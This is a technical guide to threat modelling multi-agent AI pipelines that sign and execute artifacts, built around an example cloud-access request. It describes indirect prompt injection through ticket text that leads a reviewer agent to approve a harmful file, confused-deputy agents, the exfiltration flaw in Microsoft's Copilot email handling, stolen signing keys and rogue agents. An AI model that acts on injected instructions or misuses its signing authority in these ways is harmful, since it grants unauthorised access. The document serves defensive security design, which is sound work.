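# Threat modelling for multi-agent AI pipelines with signed artifacts

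## How a multi-agent pipeline produces, signs and executes an artifact

In a multi-agent AI pipeline, several AI agents (language models that can call tools) work with people and ordinary programs to carry a task from a request to an action. One agent reads the request, others draft or check parts of the result, and a last component acts on it by granting access to a system, scheduling a payment or deploying code. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as appealing because each agent sees a shorter context and a company can specialise, audit or replace each one separately.

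An artifact is any file or message that one step of the pipeline passes to another. A forged or altered artifact can cause a real payment or change of access rights, so designers have agents, people and services sign artifacts cryptographically. However, Chen and colleagues note that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, supports signatures on the "card" that describes an agent but defines no integrity fields for the messages and artifacts that agents exchange. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, does chain signed payment mandates.

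A threat model for a multi-agent pipeline is a written account of who might attack it, what each attacker can already do, and which checks still work against that attacker. It has to be written for a specific system, and a small one is enough.

### The example pipeline

An employee files a ticket asking for read access to a cloud storage folder that holds sales reports. A proposer agent reads the ticket and writes a new version of the configuration file that governs the company's cloud account, adding one entry. At this point the file is a proposal, an unapproved artifact that describes a requested action.

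A reviewer agent compares the file with the ticket and, if it finds nothing wrong, signs the file's digest, a short value computed from the file. A human approver does the same. A release service, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, packs the unaltered file and the two approvals into a bundle and signs the bundle. The executor, also an ordinary program, holds the credentials for the cloud account. It applies the file only if three conditions hold:

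1. Both approvals cover the digest of the file that the executor is about to apply. One approval verifies under the reviewer agent's key, the other under the human approver's key.
2. The release signature verifies under the release service's key and covers the whole bundle.
3. An independent policy check allows the action.

The executor computes the digest from the file it received rather than copying a value from the bundle. The policy check is ordinary code that applies a rule to the requested change, without any agent's explanation of it. In the example, the rule permits read access for groups inside the company and refuses public access or administrator rights, no matter who has signed.

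The operator is outside this sequence but administers the platform on which everything runs. The operator also maintains the policy and the list of trusted keys, both of which the rule depends on. The list records whose key counts for which role.

### Digests, signatures and shared secrets

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character in the configuration file, even adding a space that doesn't affect its meaning, produces a different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so signing the digest effectively signs the file. The release service therefore has to leave the file unchanged, because the approvals would no longer match if it reformatted it.

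A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In the usual procedure, which the US standards institute NIST sets out in its Digital Signature Standard, a hash function first condenses the data into a digest, and the signing algorithm then uses the digest to produce the signature. The reviewer agent, the human approver and the release service each have a key pair. The executor needs only their public keys, so a break-in at the executor exposes no signing key.

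Some systems use a shared secret instead. HMAC computes an authentication code from a message and a secret key using a hash function. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key produces and verifies the code (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024, NIST draft *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*). Sender and receiver must therefore establish the secret beforehand, as NIST's *Message Authentication Codes* explains, and anyone who can check a code can also forge one. If every party in the example shared a single HMAC key, the executor could not tell the human's approval from the reviewer agent's or from one forged by another key holder.

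HMAC and public-key signatures detect alterations equally well. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with one HMAC key, held by the code around the models. When they replayed the recorded messages using Ed25519, a public-key scheme, with a separate key for each signing agent, they got the same verdict on every message. Public-key signatures also provide evidence of which party signed.

### Attestations and provenance

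A bare signature on a file doesn't show whether the signer wrote the file, tested it or merely received it, so the signer and verifier have to agree on its meaning separately. *Software attestations*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), recommends making the signer's claim explicit in an attestation, which is a signed statement with two parts. The subject identifies the artifact, usually by its digest, and the predicate contains the claim about it. In the example pipeline, both approvals are attestations whose subject is the digest of the configuration file and whose predicate is that the signer reviewed the file against the ticket and approves it.

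In *PCM (2026)*, a protocol for verifiable messages between agents, a proven approval shows that a named person answered "approve" to a request about one specific tool call, and that this person was neither an agent nor the requester.

Provenance is an attestation of where, how and from what somebody produced an artifact. SLSA grades it by how hard it is to forge. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps. The levels reflect the idea that a party should not write the description of its own work. This idea is quite relevant to agents because, as *PCM* observes, an agent that signs its own results with its own key can label them however it likes. In the example, the platform, not the proposer agent, should therefore record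 which agent wrote the file, which model it used and which ticket it worked from.

### What a valid signature leaves open

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance holds only as long as the signatory alone controls the private key. Verification establishes only which key signed which bytes, not whether the content is safe, whether it is what the requester intended, or whether anyone has permitted the action.

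*Artifact attestations*, GitHub's guide to its own service, warns that attestations do not guarantee that an artifact is secure and provide no security benefit until someone verifies them. SLSA likewise does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately make malicious software.

A signature can be valid even when the signed output departs from what was intended. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant identified by an alias. A later component translates the alias into a bank account, substitutes the attacker's account and signs its output. The signature is valid and the operation is still a permitted transfer, but the money goes to the wrong place. Each signature covers only one component's output, not the step from one output to the next. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) built the *in-toto* framework to solve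 the same problem of tampering between individually signed steps. The first condition of the acceptance rule prevents this kind of substitution by requiring the approvals to cover the very file that the executor applies, so no component may translate anything after review. This makes the pipeline less flexible, because the proposer has to write out every concrete name in advance.

Experimental evidence supports treating signature and permission as separate checks. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a four-agent pipeline whose executor could change a real database of email records. The executor required an HMAC-signed token, valid once and for one task, and then checked the action separately against a policy. In the tests, a compromised routine that forged approvals replaced the reviewing agent. All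 24 unsafe tasks in the 60-task set reached execution with both checks off, and none did with both on. In further tests, the attacker had the signing secret and only one check was on at a time. The token check stopped no unsafe tasks because the attacker could produce valid tokens, while the policy check stopped every unsafe task.

That last comparison rests on a single run of 60 trials per condition. The researchers also derived its policy from the same labels they used to score the results, so it was almost certain to catch every unsafe task. A policy written by hand, without sight of the labels, also let no unsafe task through when they tested it together with the token. The experiment gives little evidence about how good a policy an ordinary company would write. It does show why the example pipeline needs its third condition, because without it the pipeline would grant anything the key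 holders signed.

Signatures are still useful when an attack succeeds. The signed records in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) support audit and attribution after an incident, which is all the paper claims for them. They do not prevent prompt injection.

### What agents change

Software companies used digests, signatures and provenance long before language models. These methods are harder to rely on with agents, because agents read untrusted text, rewrite one another's messages and can hold credentials.

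Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as a hidden line in a job applicant's CV. In the example pipeline, the obvious place to plant it is the ticket. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, is misleading. A database can keep data and commands apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and has no such separation. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Training and filtering can make it harder, but he puts more weight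 on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, such as the policy check in the example.

Rewriting causes problems even without an attacker. Suppose the proposer agent summarises the ticket for the reviewer and drops the word "read". The file then grants full access, the reviewer finds that it matches the summary, and a genuine approval follows. Chen and colleagues separate this kind of loss from deliberate tampering because preventing loss requires explicit requirements that code can check, while tampering requires integrity protection. They cite a benchmark study by Li and Wang in which the weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent loop to 85% when an orchestrating agent delegated to subagents. A signature made after the summary protects only the summary, so verifying it won't reveal the missing word. *MemLineage (2026)*, a paper on agent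 memory, notes that a signature shows who signed an entry but not what the entry was derived from, and that existing supply-chain frameworks do not address derivations a language model performs at run time. The simplest remedy in the example is to have the reviewer agent and the human approver read the original ticket.

A misled agent with credentials becomes a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone induces to misuse its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing information, using a permission that the user did not have. Hardy concluded that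 the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but no way to indicate which it was using for each write.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it handles one party's text with another party's privileges. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a version involving two agents, in which one builds the arguments of a tool call from untrusted data and the other executes the call without the context that would reveal the problem. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

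This is why the example gives the cloud credentials to the executor and to neither agent. The reviewer agent still has one valuable power, the power to get files signed. Keeping the private key in separate code, where no model sees it, prevents the agent from leaking the key, but a deceived agent can still approve a bad file, which then receives a genuine signature.

### What has to be trusted, and four attackers

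The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for the security claims to hold. SLSA advises keeping it small, since each trusted platform adds attack surface and requires laborious manual inspection. Chen and colleagues trust the code that signs, verifies and commits, and treat every model as untrusted. Zheng and Yang also treat the model as untrusted, but they trust more of the surrounding system: the policy, the assignment of keys to roles, key management, and the component that carries out the final effect.

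In the example pipeline, the trusted part consists of the executor, the policy check, the list of trusted keys, the storage of the private keys and the platform underneath them. The release service is mostly outside it, because it holds neither approver's key and cannot get a different file accepted on its own. It could still hold a bundle back or resend an old one, because the first two conditions don't refer to time. The operator can access nearly all of the trusted part.

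Four attacker profiles follow from this layout, each starting from a different position relative to the trust boundaries. These boundaries are the points where data or control passes between parties that merit different degrees of trust. The author of a malicious proposal controls text that the agents read, such as the ticket, and tries to get honest signers to approve a harmful file. The holder of a stolen or misused signing key can produce valid signatures in the name of an agent, a person or a service. The party who alters artifacts between steps has no key but can change, swap, withhold or resend what passes between components. The insider who operates the system can use legitimate access to change the platform, the trusted keys or the policy.

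## Building the threat model step by step

A team can model threats before the pipeline exists because the work starts from a drawing of the system, not its code. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates Microsoft's documented methods to 1999 and describes a version for non-experts, who draw how data moves through the system and then work through a fixed set of questions about each part of the drawing. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends inviting testers and product owners as well as security staff, and splitting any system that the group can't cover in two hours. The access pipeline is small enough for one session.

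### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The team first lists what it has to protect, starting with the obvious asset, the sales reports. An attacker would want the other assets only as a means of reaching the reports: the three private signing keys, the executor's cloud credentials, the policy, the list of trusted keys and the log of approvals. The reports and the private keys must stay secret, while anyone may read the list of trusted keys as long as nobody changes it without authority.

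The team derives a security claim from the list and tests the design against it. "Only groups with a business need can read the sales reports" is a more useful claim than "The executor applies only signed changes", because an attacker who tricked both reviewers into signing would make the first claim false but leave the second true.

The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*).

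| Element | In the access pipeline |
|---|---|
| External entities | Employee, human approver, operator, cloud account |
| Processes | Proposer agent, reviewer agent, release service, executor with its policy check |
| Data stores | Tickets, policy, list of trusted keys, private keys, approval log |
| Data flows | Ticket to both agents and the human approver; file to the reviewer agent, the human approver and the release service; approvals to the release service; bundle, policy and key list to the executor; change to the cloud account |

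Microsoft's *Security Briefs* suggests circles for code, boxes for people and outside systems, drums for storage and dotted lines for trust boundaries. Real diagrams grow quickly. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues modelled a business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, and it had 10 processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows. They also cite research by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions sometimes helped more than the diagram in judging whether an analysis was complete. A page of prose should therefore accompany the drawing.

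Some trust boundaries in the example are easy to place. The ticket crosses one when the proposer agent reads it, because any employee can write a ticket. The approvals cross another between the reviewers and the release service, and the bundle crosses a third into the executor. A team can easily leave out the boundary the operator crosses to access the policy and the key list, because the operator takes no part in handling a ticket.

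The boundary between the proposer agent and the reviewer agent is less obvious, since both may run on the same platform and even on the same model. In his talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, Christian Schneider divides an agent system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. He treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary and trusts a message from another agent no more than that agent's least trusted input. By this rule, the reviewer agent has to treat anything the proposer agent sends as if it came from whoever wrote the ticket. Memory needs a boundary too. If the reviewer agent keeps notes between tickets, those notes are a data store through which text from last week's ticket can influence today's review.

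### STRIDE on one link

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a different security property: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six can occur on the link from the reviewer agent to the release service, which carries a signed approval and the file it covers.

| Threat (property violated) | What could happen on the link | Main defence |
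|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else (authentication) | Another program sends an approval in the reviewer agent's name | The signature has to verify under the reviewer agent's key |
| Tampering: changing data without authority (integrity) | Someone changes the file or the approval on the way | The digest or the signature no longer matches |
| Repudiation: denying an action (non-repudiation) | The team that runs the reviewer agent denies that it approved the file | A separate key for the reviewer agent, and a log that its team can't edit |
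| Information disclosure: seeing data without permission (confidentiality) | An eavesdropper learns which groups can read which folders | Encryption of the link |
| Denial of service: making the system unusable (availability) | Someone discards approvals or floods the release service with false ones | Rate limits, and an alert when a ticket waits too long |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions one shouldn't have (authorisation) | The reviewer agent's approval also counts as the human's, or a malformed message runs code in the release service | A key list that ties each key to one role, and strict checking of message formats |

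Signatures do nothing to hide the file or to get it delivered.

Analysts often shorten the exercise by considering only the threat categories that apply to each type of element, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes. For a data flow between two processes, Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) lists tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The other threats in the table come from the programs at the two ends, so an analyst who looks only at the data flow will miss them. In the same article, the team decides which threats are a real risk before choosing defences. A company might accept, for example, that its own network staff can see folder names.

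### An agent that text has misled

Suppose a sentence in the ticket convinces the reviewer agent that a manager has already cleared the request. The agent signs an approval, and everything that then travels over the link is genuine. Elevation of privilege is the closest fit for this attack, since the employee gains the effect of a permission they lack, much like the user in Hardy's confused deputy. Spoofing, in the wording of Microsoft's *threat modeling tool threats*, involves using another user's authentication information, which nobody has done. Nobody has tampered with anything either, because employees may write what they like in a ticket. An analyst who examines only this link would find nothing wrong, because the cause lies further back. To find it, the analyst has to follow the ticket's text through both agents to the executor.

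Schneider makes the same point with a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which security researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in June 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed. Copilot failed to distinguish the content of an email from an instruction, so private data left the company. The email intake, document retrieval, model call and tool connectors had each passed review. He argues that reviewing components separately treats an attack as an isolated event, while attackers plan in several steps.

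Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found some evidence for this weakness when they applied three methods for generative AI to the email system. The STRIDE-based method, which its designers had already extended with attacks on machine learning, did not identify prompt injection. The other two identified it in all four processes they examined. None of the three identified supply-chain threats or excessive agency, which means letting a model's output trigger actions without enough checks. Excessive agency is a central concern for a pipeline built to act on what agents write. The study covers one system, and the researchers themselves matched the findings to categories in OWASP's list of language-model risks.

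Two extensions of STRIDE are meant to close the gap. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, false material in an agent's context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. A is a useful reminder because it gives the misled approval its own entry, but the analyst still has to work out where the text came from and which checks would still work.

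Bandara and colleagues also built a tool that applies the categories automatically. Several vision-language models, which process images as well as text, examine a diagram, and another language model merges their findings. The evidence for the tool is thin. The researchers used about 1,200 synthetic records, and they report training curves, which they say suggest overfitting, and example outputs from before and after training. They claim the tool identifies threats more accurately but do not report precision or recall, so we do not know what share of real threats it finds or how many of its warnings are false.

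Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters and give each a meaning for AI systems:

- Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a model.
- Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models.
- Repudiation becomes the loss of provenance.
- Information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data by querying the model.
- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
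- Elevation of privilege becomes a bypass of the model's safety training.

Mauri and Damiani had published a different method under the same name in 2021. These meanings fit a signed pipeline rather poorly. Altering an approval does not poison a model, and a reviewer agent can approve a plausible but unjustified request without violating its safety training. A team that adopts STRIDE-AI would still have to go through the six ordinary STRIDE threats.

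Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on one chatbot in a sandbox. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and the success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they cleaned the retrieved documents and marked them off from the chatbot's instructions. This result is evidence about those two defences, but it doesn't show that STRIDE-AI finds threats that plain STRIDE would miss, because the researchers didn't compare the two. The reported rates of 85% and 75% for individual kinds of attack are also odd, because each kind had 10 prompts and therefore 30 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 10 or 30 gives either rate.

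### Attacker profiles and assumptions

STRIDE yields a list of separate threats. An attacker profile shows which of them one attacker could combine from a given starting point. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single sentence that names an actor, their access or knowledge, the action, its impact and the consequence. A profile for a signed pipeline also needs a field for the attacker's limits, which shows which checks still hold against them, and one for the evidence left behind, which determines whether anyone could identify them afterwards.

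| Field | Author of a malicious proposal |
|---|---|
| Goal | Read access to the sales reports for a group that has no need of them |
| Starting access | An ordinary staff account that can file tickets |
| Capabilities | Chooses every word of the ticket; can file several tickets and see which ones succeed |
| Limits | Holds no signing key; can't edit the file, the policy or the key list; can't get public access or administrator rights past the policy check |
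| Evidence left | The ticket under the author's account, the file, both approvals and the executor's log |
| What would stop it | A policy that lists which groups may read which folder; a human approver who confirms the need with the folder's owner |

The goal has to be something the policy would allow. The evidence is strong only if the account's owner wrote the ticket. If someone else took over the account, the records lead to the wrong person.

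Schneider also recommends profiling each agent in two versions, one that goes rogue and one that somebody turns against its own user. In the example, either version of the reviewer agent could approve any file, but neither could supply the human's approval.

Profiles depend on assumptions, which the team should write down together with a person responsible for each and a way of checking it. The access pipeline has at least four:

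- No model can read a private key.
- The executor's copy of the key list is the authorised one.
- The human approver reads the ticket and the file themselves, not an agent's summary of them.
- No attacker holds two positions at once, such as author and administrator.

A program can test the first two but not the third, so the third is a weak foundation for the claim about the sales reports. The fourth is a simplification that lets the team examine attackers one at a time before considering combinations.

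### Attack trees and the cheapest attack

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Leo and colleagues credit the idea to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who introduced it in 1999. At an OR node any one of the branches is enough, while an AND node needs all of them. The leaves are concrete actions. If each leaf has an estimated cost, the cost of the cheapest attack follows from two rules:

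```
cost of an OR node  = the minimum of its branches' costs
cost of an AND node = the sum of its branches' costs
```

The goal from the attacker profile can serve as the root. All costs here are illustrative and have no particular unit.

```
Unjustified read access to the sales reports (OR)    40
├── Deceive both reviews                             40
├── Steal both approval keys (AND)                   80
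│   ├── Reviewer agent's key                         30
│   └── Human approver's key                         50
└── Suborn an administrator                          60
```

Stealing the keys costs 30 + 50 = 80 because the executor requires both approvals. An attacker with both keys doesn't need the release service's key, as long as the service packs any file that arrives with two valid approvals. Bribing or pressuring an administrator costs 60. The cheapest attack is therefore to get past the two reviews by deception, which costs min(40, 80, 60) = 40.

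The tree becomes more useful when the team changes a number and recalculates.

| Change to the pipeline | Deceive reviews | Steal keys | Suborn administrator | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Better key storage | 40 | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Reviews that are harder to deceive | 70 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Both keys in one vault | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Better key storage might raise the costs of the two thefts to 90 and 110, but the minimum stays at 40 because an attacker who can deceive the reviewers doesn't need their keys. Better reviews raise the minimum only to 60, because the administrator then becomes the cheapest target. Storing both keys in a vault that costs 30 to break into would lower the minimum to 30, because a single theft would yield both keys.

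The vault also shows the main weakness of the sum rule, which assumes that the steps under an AND node share no work. This is why deceiving both reviewers is a single leaf in the tree. One well-written ticket might mislead both the agent and the human, so adding two separate costs would overstate the difficulty.

Costs also depend on the attacker. A dishonest administrator doesn't need to corrupt anyone, so the cost of that branch falls to zero, and the team should recalculate the tree for each attacker profile. The cheapest attack isn't always the most likely, because some attackers care more about avoiding detection than about effort. Schneider annotates each node with skill, time and detectability as well as cost, and gives each defence an estimated bypass rate. He provides no data for his example rates, such as a filter blocking about 85% of injected instructions, so a team would have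 to measure its own.

### Choosing mitigations and revising the model

In the example, the tree is a reason to spend on the reviews and the policy before the key storage. Microsoft also suggests checking whether the threats cluster in one place, since a cluster may call for a redesign. Many of the threats here come from the ticket's free text, which reaches both agents and the human approver. Having employees pick the folder and the group from lists would remove most of that text. The team should record which threat each mitigation addresses, what risk remains and who accepted it.

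Microsoft describes threats as permanent as long as the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. With agents, a threat can become more serious even if the diagram stays the same. For example, the supplier may replace the reviewer agent's model with a version that is easier to deceive, and the cost of 40 in the tree would then be out of date. The team should therefore retest the reviewer agent whenever its model changes.

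A new tool adds a data flow to the diagram. It also comes with a description that the agent reads to decide when to use it, and Schneider warns that the tool's supplier can change this text after the company has approved it. He recommends pinning the approved version. Keys change when a human approver leaves or somebody replaces an old key, and the operator then has to edit the trusted key list, which is itself an asset. One way to catch these changes is to store the model version, the digests of the tool descriptions and the digest of the key list with the threat model. A simple program can compare them with the running pipeline and trigger a review when they differ.

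### Automated threat modelling

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and colleagues which found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to overlooking threats. Several groups have built tools that use language models to do part of this manual work.

ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues developed at Amazon Web Services, takes a code repository and produces threats, attack trees and mitigations. It also matches each attack step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Language models write the drafts, ordinary code checks their structure, and people can correct the results at three points. On seven sample applications, it generated an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. A run took about nine minutes and cost $7.78.

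A panel of language models scored ThreatForest's threats, trees and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but judged only 29% of the ATT&CK matches defensible. When the researchers gave the whole task to the same model in a single call, that share rose to 63%. The threats and mitigations also scored higher, although the model produced only 87 attack steps on average. They blame the component that picks techniques by the similarity of their descriptions. Its mistakes can also affect ThreatForest's estimates of how likely an attacker is to reach each node of a tree, because those estimates use the similarity scores.

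The most common defects in ThreatForest's threat statements were exaggerated claims and references to components missing from its own description of the application. Leo and colleagues did not measure how often ThreatForest invents a threat. Their scores also come from language models, which may overlook the same things ThreatForest does.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used a more objective test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They ran their own tool, ThreMoLIA, and Microsoft's rule-based tool on two applications whose developers had built in 70 known vulnerabilities. ThreMoLIA covered 65 of them in its best configuration and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The difference was largest for the 10 vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support feature, all of which Microsoft's tool missed. This supports the view that the standard rules don't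 adequately cover threats involving language models. But the best configuration merged the results of two prompts on one of the applications. The researchers also did not count false positives, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored perfectly.

The tools look worse in comparisons with human analysts. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly relative to the humans and were weakest on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar shortfall for three LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, although the LLMs also suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list. These findings are compatible with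 the better results on planted vulnerabilities, which may be easier to cover than the threats an expert would notice.

Some outputs are unusable. In tests reported in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models invented STRIDE categories and references, and gave explanations that contradicted their answers. The paper advises against using the tested models as autonomous threat modellers. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Leo and colleagues and Adamov and colleagues both tested models released in 2025.

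Human review, the usual remedy, may catch few errors if the reviewer sees the tool's answer first. In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), all 21 participants who received advice from a language model took the first advice it generated, and the groups with access to a model accepted more false threats. The sample was small, and most of the 21 had little or no security training. Even so, a team can guard against the problem with little effort by writing its own list of threats before it looks at the tool's.

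## What the standard threat catalogues cover

A team that has written its own list of threats can check it against published catalogues. Each catalogue sorts threats differently, by stage of production, part of the agent system, type of risk or attacker's technique, and this affects which threats an analyst finds. For example, an analyst who sorts by stage can easily notice that someone could replace a file on its way to the executor, but is less likely to notice that the text of a ticket could lead an agent to approve a bad request.

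### Threats by stage of the supply chain

SLSA, the specification that grades provenance, also contains a threat model for the software supply chain, the steps that lead from source code to a program in use. SLSA announced version 1.2 in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025) and still listed it as current in June 2026. The threat model labels the stages of the chain from A to I, and the last column below applies them to the access pipeline.

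| Stage | Threat | Known case | In the access pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | The producer deliberately makes harmful software | SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as anti-spyware | The company itself wants to grant improper access |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | Someone gets a harmful change in through the normal process | A SushiSwap contractor pushed a change that redirected cryptocurrency | A ticket leads to a harmful file, and both reviewers approve it |
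| C. Source code management | Someone changes the source through an administrative interface or a break-in | Attackers added two changes through PHP's own code server | An administrator replaces the stored file |
| D. External build parameters | Someone builds from the wrong source or with the wrong settings | The Great Suspender, whose published version did not match its stated source | The release service packs a file from the wrong location |
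| E. Build process | Someone tampers with the build or its provenance | Attackers planted code in SolarWinds' build platform | An attacker takes over the release service |
| F. Artifact publication | Someone uploads a package that the official process did not produce | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file | The executor receives a bundle that the release service did not make |
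| G. Distribution channel | Someone replaces the package in storage or in transit | A researcher ran copies of package registries that could have served malicious packages | Someone changes the bundle on its way to the executor |
| H. Package selection | The user requests a package they didn't intend | An attacker gave a malicious package a name similar to Browserify | The executor picks up the bundle for another ticket |
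| I. Usage | The user runs the package in an unsafe way | Default passwords left in place | Staff share the reports after getting access |

A team should check stage F first. SLSA describes it as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. If the executor accepted bundles from anyone, an attacker wouldn't need to deceive a reviewer or break into the release service. Dependencies such as libraries have their own threats at every stage. SLSA 1.2 doesn't explicitly address those threats but suggests applying the specification to each dependency in turn.

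The specification has two tracks. The Build track covers how a package was built from its source. The Source track, new in version 1.2, covers how the source itself was produced.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists but may be unsigned or incomplete | A version control system stores the source and identifies each revision |
| 2 | A hosted platform signs the provenance, which exposes tampering after the build | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the system records who changed what and when |
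| 3 | A hardened platform also prevents tampering during the build | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own controls, such as required tests |
| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people review every change to protected branches |

The evidence is useful only if someone compares it with expected values. In one of SLSA's examples, a package should come from a project's official repository, but an attacker builds it from a modified copy on the same trusted platform. The provenance has a valid signature and accurately identifies the copy as the source. The verifier rejects the package because that source is not the official repository. The executor could similarly require provenance that identifies the company's own ticket system and release service.

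SLSA's build track fits the example fairly well. A build may leave its input unchanged, so packing the file and approvals into a bundle counts as a build. The definition of source fits less well. Source is an artifact that people wrote or reviewed directly, and provenance under the specification goes back no further. The configuration file qualifies as source because the human approver reviews it, but the proposer agent reads the ticket before the supply chain begins.

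The Source track also reserves approval for humans. At Level 4, SLSA requires two trusted people for each change, either a submitter and a separate reviewer or two reviewers. In the access pipeline, one agent submits, another reviews and one human approves, so it is one person short. An organisation may grant an exception to a "trusted robot", which is authorised automation whose identity and code nobody can influence alone. This definition suits the specification's examples, such as a program that copies code between repositories. It gives less assurance for a language-model agent, because an attacker can change the agent's behaviour with a sentence in a ticket, without touching its code.

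### Threats by part of the agent system

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes guides specifically about agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, T1 to T17, in version 1.1 from December. It sorts them largely by the capability that an attacker exploits. An analyst begins by asking whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory, and the answers determine which threats to consider. Several of them bear directly on signed approvals:

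- **T8, repudiation and untraceability:** Nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. The recommended defences include signed logs that nobody can alter.
- **T9, identity spoofing:** An attacker acts as an agent or a user. This includes stealing an agent's permanent identity, which lets the attacker call services directly and avoid the guardrails on the agent's conversations.
- **T10, overwhelming the human in the loop:** An attacker exploits the limits of the people who check decisions.
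- **T12, communication poisoning:** An attacker spreads false information through the channels between agents. The defences include authenticating messages and requiring several agents to agree on critical decisions.
- **T16, protocol abuse:** An attacker uses a flaw in a protocol such as A2A, for example to bypass a request for consent.
- **T17, supply-chain compromise:** A model, library or tool is harmful before it becomes part of the agent.

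Agreement among agents would help less in the access pipeline than T12 suggests, because the same ticket could mislead both agents. In its discussion of rogue agents, OWASP also notes that cryptographic attestation mechanisms for language models do not yet exist. The reviewer agent's signature therefore gives the executor no assurance about the state of the reviewer's model.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, a method that sorts threats by seven layers of an agent system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it lacks categories for attacks on machine learning and doesn't explicitly consider how agents affect one another.

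| Layer | Contents | A threat in the access pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in contact with users and other systems | A false reviewer agent sends approvals |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | A ticket gets past the reviewer agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Someone alters the approval log |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An intruder moves from another system to the one that stores the keys |
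| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | The proposer agent uses a library with hidden malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | An outsider copies old tickets that name groups and folders |
| 1. Foundation models | The language models | A replacement model is easier to deceive |

The layers help a team look in places it would otherwise skip, such as the monitoring system. But a layer's entries can cover less than its title suggests. All seven threats that Huang lists under Layer 6 concern AI agents that do security work. They apply to the reviewer agent, which someone could evade or take over, but not to the policy check or the list of trusted keys, which also seem to belong in that layer. For example, none of the seven covers somebody quietly loosening a policy rule.

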